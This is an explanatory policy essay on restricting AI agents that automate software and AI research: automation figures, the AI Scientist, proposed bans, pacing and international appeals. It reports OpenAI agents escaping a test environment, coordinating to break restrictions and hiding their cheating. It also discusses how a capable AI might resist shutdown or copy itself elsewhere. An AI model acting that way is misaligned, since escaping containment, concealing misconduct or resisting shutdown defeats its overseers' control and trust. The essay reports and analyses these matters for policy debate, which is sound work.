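# Whether and how to restrict AI systems that automate software engineering and scientific research

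## What these systems do now, and where a limit could apply

An AI work system is an AI model, equipped with tools and instructions, that carries out whole software engineering or research tasks, alone or with other such systems. The most familiar kind is the coding agent. A programmer describes a bug or a new feature, and the agent reads the code, changes it and runs it to see whether the change works.

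Such systems are recent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how coding changed at the company, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023 its staff wrote their code by hand. For the next two years they copied short snippets from chatbots. Agents that could edit whole files came in 2025, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents.

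Much of the argument about limiting these systems concerns one group of users, the AI companies themselves. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now use AI work systems for the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, a practice called automated AI research. Its most extreme form is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human involvement. Some companies use that term loosely for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the reporters that RSI in this loose sense has gone on for years, because people have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthropic said in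 June that RSI in the strict sense had not yet arrived. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes what might follow, an "intelligence explosion", as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Researchers disagree about whether automated AI research would cause one.

### How an agent works through a task

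A language model by itself only produces text. To make it carry out tasks, engineers wrap it in a program that treats some of that text as commands, such as opening a file, searching records, or running tests. The program executes each command and feeds the output back to the model, which produces the next command. This repeats until the tests pass, the budget runs out, or the model outputs a message that it has finished or is stuck.

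Anthropic tests each new model on a small version of this cycle. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparisons between models and with the person are more informative than the 52 figure alone.

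In another of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days.

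Agents also work in teams. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, sharing findings as they went, closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of compute (the computing hardware and time used to train, test and run AI models). People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

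### How much of the work is automated

The best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026. Chan and colleagues put the share for January 2025 in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. This leaves out scripts and experimental code, and the company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more with those included. The share measures who typed the lines, so an engineer may still have chosen the goal, rejected earlier attempts and read the final version. The volume of code is also a poor guide to progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

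A second Anthropic figure is a more direct measure of who does the research. The share of research and development that Claude carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September. The report also includes measures of how well people oversee the company's agents and where its compute goes. Fortune explains that Claude can complete most of a given task in the 26% category "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", with people still supervising. Since Claude writes much of the code, much of the other 74% is presumably work in which a person steers it more closely.

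OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measures success at tasks instead. Its estimates appeared on 18 November in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main ones:

| Work that researchers handed to agents | Completed without human help | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% (October 2026) | 23% (March 2026) |
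| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% (October 2026) | 13% (March 2026) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% (August to mid-October 2026) | none given |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% (August to mid-October 2026) | none given |

The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not of all OpenAI's research. OpenAI also warned that its staff may have changed what they delegated between March and October. The rise understates the agents' improvement if staff came to trust them with harder problems, and overstates it if staff learned which problems to keep for themselves.

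People still direct the research and step in when agents need help. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), sorts AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents had taken on more of every kind of work since January, and by mid-August they were putting in 3.1 workdays for each human workday in the research organization. Yet high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI nevertheless declared that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic similarly says that Claude matches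 or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing which experiments are worth running.

The companies reported all of these numbers about themselves, and outsiders have had trouble checking them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR's tests of public models offer a partial check. They estimate the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete half the time. In Anthropic's summary, that length grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. By November 2026 these capabilities had become harder to measure,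 according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The evidence supports the direction of change well, but it does not establish the exact level of automation at any company.

### A research paper without a human writer

Researchers outside the frontier companies have built their own systems. The AI Scientist, a pipeline from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities, attempts to carry out an entire machine-learning study. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes four phases.

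The system first uses a language model to build an archive of research directions within a field that the user names, each with a title, a rationale and a plan for experiments. It searches the published literature and discards ideas that too closely resemble existing work. The system then runs experiments, starting from code that people supply or writing its own. When it writes its own, it explores many versions of the program as branches of a tree. It carries the best version forward from a first trial through tuning and the main experiments to ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. It keeps notes as it goes, like a laboratory journal. In the third phase, it fills in a conference template section by section and looks up literature to cite, writing a justification for each citation. Finally, an automated reviewer produces five reviews of the paper and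 combines them into a decision.

To test the system's output, the researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue, with the organizers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. Two of the papers fell short of the average threshold for acceptance. The third scored above it, with 6, 7 and 6, and the organizers said that they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

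The result shows little more than that a machine-written paper can pass ordinary peer review. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, and when the researchers reviewed the three papers, they judged none good enough for the main conference. They had also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not alter them. Lu and colleagues reply that without this selection the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but selecting good ideas is the part of research that Anthropic and OpenAI report people still do. Peer review is also inconsistent. In an earlier study at another leading conference, human reviewers scored 66% on a measure of agreement for which random decisions would give 50%. But the trial dates from early 2025, and the scores that the system's automated reviewer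 gives its papers have risen with each generation of underlying models. The system runs experiments only on computers, though the researchers expect the same approach to suit other sciences where automated laboratories can do the physical work.

### Four places for a limit

Suppose a frontier developer is preparing a new coding agent, and a hospital wants to use it to maintain the software that controls its drug dispensing. A limit could apply when the developer trains the model, when the developer's own staff use the agent, when it goes on sale, or when the hospital decides whether to accept its code.

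Training gives the model its abilities. A rule at this stage might cap the compute for a training run or halt the run until certain safeguards are in place. The agent would then be weaker, arrive later or never exist, and the hospital would have to use its predecessor. OpenAI imposed such a limit on itself in July 2026, after agents it was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it tightened its research environments.

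Once the model exists, its developer can use it inside the company (internal deployment), often well before any customer sees it. A limit at this point might confine the agent to machines without internet access, or keep it off research into its own successor. The hospital would notice nothing at first, because the limit would affect the speed and safety of work on the next model. On 7 August, OpenAI required staff to run its new Astra model only in higher-security environments, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI tracked, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. A limit on one model can thus leave the total computing power used for AI research nearly unchanged.

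A limit on release would keep the agent from the hospital and from a criminal looking for security flaws in the hospital's network. It would not stop the developer from using the same agent to build the next one, which matters to anyone whose main worry is recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover internal research uses inadequately or do not specify what companies must report.

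The last point where a limit could apply is acceptance, when a profession or an institution decides what work it will take. The hospital could buy the agent and still refuse any change to the dispensing software that a qualified engineer had not read and signed for. This rule would be a form of human authorship, which requires a person to produce, understand or answer for a piece of work. The rule doesn't reduce the agent's abilities, but the hospital can use its output only as fast as people can read it. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck in its own engineering. The AI Scientist trial is a precedent in science. The system's makers decided beforehand to withdraw every paper after review, whatever the verdict, because researchers had not yet settled standards for publishing fully automated work. The paper that passed review was therefore kept out of the proceedings,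 although nobody had restricted the system itself.

Preserving alternatives affects what people can do without the system, rather than what the system may do. The hospital might let the agent work freely and still maintain a fallback capacity consisting of two engineers who can repair the dispensing software by hand, a contract with a second supplier, and a drill for returning to last month's version. Banning the agent would not create this capacity, and the hospital could buy the agent without losing it. But alternatives can decline without anyone deciding that they should. At OpenAI, attendance at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments fell in 2026 as people took their questions to agents, and one team stopped holding them. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep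 the agents.

People take four broad positions on these choices. Supporters of a ban, or of a moratorium that lasts until stated conditions are met, would forbid the most dangerous uses, above all fully autonomous self-improvement. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called such self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in an interview with Fortune. Advocates of pacing would let development continue but limit its speed or attach safety conditions to each step. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A third group would build without limits, because they expect the benefits of faster research to outweigh its dangers or expect restrictions to do more harm than the systems. The fourth would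 not restrict development but would strengthen human skills, institutions and fallbacks, so that society could still refuse or replace the systems if it had to.

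## The case for a ban or moratorium

Supporters of a ban do not all want to forbid the same thing. Some want a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people across most intellectual work. Others want a moratorium on recursive self-improvement, to last until somebody shows how to do it safely. Both camps rely on roughly the same argument:

1. AI systems that build their own successors may improve faster than people can check or control them.
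2. If people lost control of such systems, they might never regain it.
3. Nobody can yet show that the process is safe.
4. When a mistake could be permanent and could harm everyone, whoever wants to take the risk should first have to show that it is acceptably small.

Governments should therefore forbid the process until a builder meets that burden. Someone could expect self-improving AI to turn out well and still accept every step of this argument, because it depends on how bad and how lasting the harm could be.

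### Losing control, and regaining it

Each research task that a developer hands to agents leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake. If a system with a slightly wrong aim trained its successor, and that successor trained another, the aim could pass to each new system without anyone having inspected the code or data that carried it. Developers would also have less time between finding a fault in one model and putting the next to work.

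Much of the testimony about this danger comes from the developers. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Anthropic's warning in June that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that this process "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on keeping AI to its intended aims, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites Amodei's and Hubinger's statements as evidence against the company.

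Company warnings are awkward evidence because they come from people who know the systems well, but some people regard talk of doom as one more form of industry hype, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Warnings can also become stronger when others repeat them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* presents Anthropic's June report as a warning that a model perhaps two years away could evade human control entirely, but Anthropic had added that self-improvement "is not inevitable". Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, claims that most experts expect people to lose the ability to monitor, understand or control AI that improves itself. He cites no survey, but the case for a ban or moratorium requires only the weaker claim that people may lose that ability.

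Supporters also point to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, over 1,000 agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the escape. Axios adds that the agents were looking for the answers to their assignment and tried to hide the cheating.

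The escape shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents and not know it for days. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, since the agents were doing a hacking exercise, not designing a successor. OpenAI also found the breach and responded to it. The claim that people might never regain control therefore rests on reasoning about more capable systems. A regulator can withdraw a faulty drug because the drug does not resist, but an AI system that plans well could foresee an attempt to shut it down and would have a reason to prevent it, since it cannot finish its task once it is off. It could copy itself to machines that its developer does not own. If it also surpassed its overseers at hacking and persuasion, they might not get a second chance to shut it down.

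A simple inequality shows why even a small chance of such an outcome weighs so heavily. Let Δp be the amount by which a delay lowers the probability of a permanent catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, and C everything that the delay costs. Judged by expected value, the delay is worth having when

Δp × L > C

If the catastrophe would kill all of the world's roughly eight billion people, a delay that lowered its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. But a delay may lower the risk only slightly, even if the risk is high. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could still oppose a moratorium because they expect researchers to waste the extra time, which would leave the risk almost unchanged, or a less careful developer to take the lead, which would raise it. Opponents also put the harm from a delay far higher than supporters do, because they count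 the cures and discoveries that would come late.

Company leaders have the second possibility in mind when they make their support for a pause conditional on others pausing too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects several such remarks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also slowed. For the same reason, the two bills in Congress would pair their domestic bans with export controls and a search for international agreements.

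### Why the builder should have to prove safety

Supporters of a ban want AI to be proven safe before it is permitted. They compare this to the rules that drug companies must give a regulator trial evidence before selling a new medicine, and that nobody may run a nuclear reactor without a licence. In a briefing for the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, the think tank ICFG urged governments to recognise that long-term planning agents "should be prohibited until proven safe". A public statement of October 2025, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted both conditions in a draft bill in March.

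Supporters argue that the burden belongs with the builders, partly because the builders have the evidence. Anthropic, for instance, could withhold much of the evidence behind METR's assessment. Builders also collect the profits, while the risk extends to people who never agreed to it. The companies themselves once accepted some of the burden. According to Sanders's September release, Meta promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems passed the point at which the companies could operate them safely. Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023 and, according to the Future of Life Institute, abandoned it in 2026. Supporters conclude that companies will not keep such promises under competition and that only a law would bind them.

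The comparison with medicine is imperfect because dangerous AI systems may be harder to test safely. A drug trial starts with a few volunteers, and doctors can stop it if they fall ill. Developers can test an AI system in a sealed environment, but OpenAI's agents broke out of one, and agents that hide their cheating can make the results unreliable. If no acceptable test exists, a ban "until proven safe" would be permanent. Some supporters would accept that because they think nobody should build a system that nobody can test. A more moderate reply is that developers need not prove there is no risk at all. A developer might show, for instance, that its agents stay contained even when skilled attackers help them try to escape, and that its inspectors reliably find faults that other staff have planted in a model. The federal bills leave this standard to an agency that does not yet exist, and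 that agency would have to settle most of the dispute over what counts as proof.

The rule also seems to apply in both directions. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids everything, because inaction carries risks too. Anyone who demands proof that AI research is safe can therefore be asked to prove that stopping it is safe. Supporters answer that a government can lift a moratorium next year but cannot undo a loss of control. That difference is real but smaller than it first looks, since nobody can bring back patients who die waiting for a delayed treatment. Scale is a better reason to treat the two risks differently, because delay harms many people but leaves a society that can still reverse its decision.

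### What the bills would forbid

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, first proposed an indirect restriction. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. In September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to impose a direct ban. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose one. The sponsors had not then released the bill's full text, so its terms come from their official summary.

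Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, combine two measures of different length. Nobody could ever develop or deploy superintelligence. Separately, all "advanced AI development" would pause until a new federal regulator was working and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system that meets either one counts:

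- **Human-level ability.** The system's capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or somebody could easily modify it to reach that level.
- **Disempowerment.** The system is capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. If a company built superintelligence anyway, the agency would supervise its destruction. A person who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would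 face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The Human Control Over AI Act, a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would ban certain processes rather than a level of ability. CNBC reported, based on Khanna's summary, that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or that, on their own, change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The ban would last until federal guardrails were in place and a new agency approved the activity.

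That agency would license the training and deployment of models and regulate the advanced chips the companies use. Auditors inside every frontier developer would report directly to it. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging systems or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna said he had drawn on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, rather than on requests from AI executives. Once the agency began to grant approvals, his ban would become a licensing system, which is close to what advocates of pacing want.

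A third proposal, SB 11, is before the California legislature. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the state's new AI bills, calls it "an outright moratorium". SB 11 was introduced on 7 December and is evidently the bill that The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) attributes to state senator Jerry McNerney, which would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), lawmakers presented the moratorium as part of a package that also covers human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI. Other bills introduced that day would pace development without stopping it, and Mowshowitz endorsed two of those but not SB 11.

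The urgency in Sacramento comes from short forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that sponsors two of the other bills, thinks the full form could begin in 2027. But a state moratorium might not last. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress passed it as drafted, SB 11 could lose its force in the years its supporters worry about most.

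### What governments have asked for

Campaigners began seeking an international limit before legislators did. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers did not pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026). In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, called for international "red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

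On 21 September 2026 a group of national leaders published their own appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Most of its 22 signatories are heads of state or government, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The president of the European Commission also signed, and Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. Neither the United States nor China, where the leading developers are, had signed at publication.

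The leaders start from the same worries as the campaigners. They mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and they insist that AI remain under human control. They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

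The appeal contains no ban, pause or limit on recursive self-improvement, and does not use the term. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting. Testing would come before deployment, but a developer can use a model to build the next one without deploying it to the public. The leaders' 22 signatures therefore do not amount to support for a moratorium.

Campaigners noticed the gap within days. On 24 September AI Safety Connect, which brings governments, companies and researchers together around international AI meetings, published a civil-society statement titled "As countries come together on AI, we urge limiting recursive self-improvement". The Future of Life Institute said the same day that it welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but that the situation required "practical solutions".

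Brakel (2026), the institute's policy director, was more specific four days later in *We must pressure AI companies*. He called the leaders' appeal an excellent first step and took up a demand from the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, that countries press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have done the work to make it safe. He also asked for investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and warned governments against shielding the companies from liability. Brakel's demand resembles a moratorium in that the limit would last until a condition is met, but it relies on pressure rather than on criminal law, as the American bills do.

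By 18 November the institute had singled out Anthropic. In a statement issued ahead of the company's stock market listing, it reported that the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman and Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of Hugging Face, had joined other prominent people in condemning the company's activities. The sentence it quoted from their joint text concerns Anthropic's political influence and its "reckless bid for technological dominance", so their signatures are poor evidence of support for any particular law. Aguirre made a clearer demand, that Anthropic stop its drive for self-improvement immediately and push for binding legislation that would make its competitors stop as well.

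### What supporters would still permit

Few supporters of a ban want to end AI research altogether. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers systems dangerous when they have a high degree of all three, and he would let companies build systems with only one or two, which he calls tool AI. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is extremely capable but handles a single subject and takes no action, while a self-driving car acts by itself but only on the road. Today's coding agents are closer to the systems he considers dangerous, since they act for hours at a time and run on models that can discuss almost anything. An assistant that suggested each change and waited for a programmer to accept it would have much less autonomy, even if it used the same model.

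Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, is a design for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. He and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. The design has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over those theories, with the likelier ones counting for more:

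P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a researcher asks whether a new compound will kill a bacterium. One theory of how the compound works has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 90% chance of success. A rival theory has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20% chance. The system would weigh both theories and answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, rather than the 90% implied by the more probable theory alone.

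A Scientist AI is meant to be safe because of how it is trained. Developers train an agent by rewarding it for results, and it may learn to pursue results they did not intend. A Scientist AI would get no reward for anything that happened after it answered. Training would push it towards the one correct probability for each question given the data, so in theory it would gain nothing by distorting an answer to influence events. Its designers want it to help scientists form hypotheses and choose experiments. They also propose using it to estimate, before another AI system acts, the probability that the action would cause harm. Software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

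Someone could turn such a predictor into an agent without much work. A short program could ask it which command would most probably make a failing test pass, run that command, add the result to the data and ask again. The same loop turns a language model into a coding agent. The predictor would still have no goals of its own, but the combination would pursue whatever goal the user had typed in. The commercial incentive to build it would also be strong. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools, because a system that chooses its own next step works faster and learns more than one that waits for a person. The quick move from chatbots that wrote snippets of code to coding agents supports his argument.

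Bengio's design might thus reduce the danger that a system develops harmful aims by accident, but it offers less protection against people who supply harmful aims themselves. Developers could keep the model on their own servers, refuse automated chains of questions and run the harm estimate on every action, but anyone who stole the model could remove all three protections. A law that permitted Scientist AI would also have to govern what users attach to it.

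### A coding agent under the Sanders–Casar definition

Whether the Sanders–Casar ban would leave such tools alone depends on its definition. The hospital's coding agent is a useful test, because hardly anyone would call it superintelligent. It does one narrow job, but it runs on a general-purpose frontier model. Under the human-level part of the definition, the verdict depends on three phrases that the summary leaves open:

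| Wording | Reading that spares the agent | Reading that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| "human cognitive performance" | The best specialist in each field | An ordinary adult |
| "domains or tasks" | Most kinds of intellectual work | Many different tasks within software |
| "easily be modified" | Small changes to settings | New tools, instructions or further training |

The agent is legal on the narrow readings, because Anthropic still rates Claude below skilled researchers at choosing experiments. But it is superintelligence on the broad readings, because the underlying model surely outperforms an ordinary adult at programming, mathematics and much else. The broad readings are not far-fetched. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term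 that usually means roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work.

The disempowerment part of the definition is less likely to cover the agent. A model with strong hacking skills might be able to "undermine" a government in some loose sense, but the definition requires the ability to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity as a whole. Nobody can test for that directly, so an agency would have to infer it from hacking exercises and similar trials. The sponsors' press release also includes systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban, while under the summary the agency would have the developer remove that ability. A model that evaded a shutdown command in a laboratory test might therefore have to be destroyed under the press release, but would need repair under the summary.

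Critics can fairly object that such a definition covers too much. Read broadly, it would mean the hospital's supplier commits a serious crime by selling a product that programmers already use every day. Such a reading would also defeat Sanders and Casar's plan to let advanced development resume once the regulator has rules. If current general-purpose models already count as superintelligence, every better one would too, and the regulator would have no frontier models left to approve. Scientist AI could also fall under the permanent ban, because someone could easily modify it into an agent.

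One reply is that the breadth is deliberate. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before humans lose control of it, so a cautious legislator sets the limit well below that level and accepts some mistaken prohibitions, which a later law can correct. This argument supports a broad temporary pause better than a broad permanent ban. The best reply is to change the wording, perhaps to Sanders's own description of superintelligence, in a post quoted by Axios, as "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". A system would have to meet both conditions, and the hospital's agent meets neither. However, an agency might not learn that a system can operate beyond human control until it does so, so the final text would need warning signs that inspectors could measure earlier.

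Khanna's approach avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how capable an agent is. The hospital could keep its agent, but the developer could not let the same agent improve itself. His bill would have to define how much human direction distinguishes ordinary research with AI from self-improvement. If it used "self-improvement" as strictly as Anthropic does, the ban would at first forbid nothing that companies were doing, since none had crossed that line by June. If it used the term in the looser sense that John Thickstun describes, the ban would forbid something companies have done for years.

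## The case for pacing and conditions

Many people who fear automated AI research, including several who run the companies doing it, would let it continue, but no faster than the safeguards around it improve. They would also make further steps depend on conditions that somebody outside the company can check.

Supporters of pacing compare how fast the capabilities of AI systems grow with how fast the means of controlling them (tests, monitoring software, secure computers, laws) improve. If capabilities grow faster, developers understand each new model less well than the one before, however careful they are. Slowing capabilities narrows the gap, and so does improving the safeguards sooner. Halting the research altogether would hinder safety researchers, who learn most from the systems they hope to control.

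In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so using them to study the dangers of AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can do both. Amodei thinks that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. This is a reply to the worry that researchers would waste a delay. It is also a reason to prefer small steps to one long halt, since each generation of models is likely to reveal problems that the previous one could not.

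### What developers and their staff asked for

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* set out an early version of this position, arguing that the world would be better off with the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it, but it did not offer to stop on its own. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company was "urging an industrywide pause", although it had asked only for the means to carry one out.

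The means to coordinate and verify a pause do not exist yet. According to Anthropic, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic expects checking to be harder than in nuclear arms control, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and the computing equipment has many ordinary uses. Any developer could pause alone now, but Anthropic thinks that would mainly change which company leads.

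In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories made this request because, they said, competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao of Meta.

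Someone could sign the statement without favouring any particular limit, and the signatories' personal comments differ on what should follow. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

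By September Amodei wanted an actual slowdown, because AI was increasingly speeding up the construction of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside examiners the same continuing access its employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would help, since some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

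In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recast the plan as five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and the benefits are so large. In June, Anthropic had sounded more open to a temporary pause.

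### Conditions a government could set

Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki, Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark, Hinton and Bengio, proposed a set of options for governments in September. The first would give governments more information, since much of the evidence about automated research never leaves the companies. Governments could require standard reports on how much of the research AI systems do, how quickly algorithms improve, how a company divides its spending among human researchers, experiments and AI researchers, and who decides to widen a model's internal use. Independent examiners could test a model before the company uses it internally, or work inside the company permanently, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

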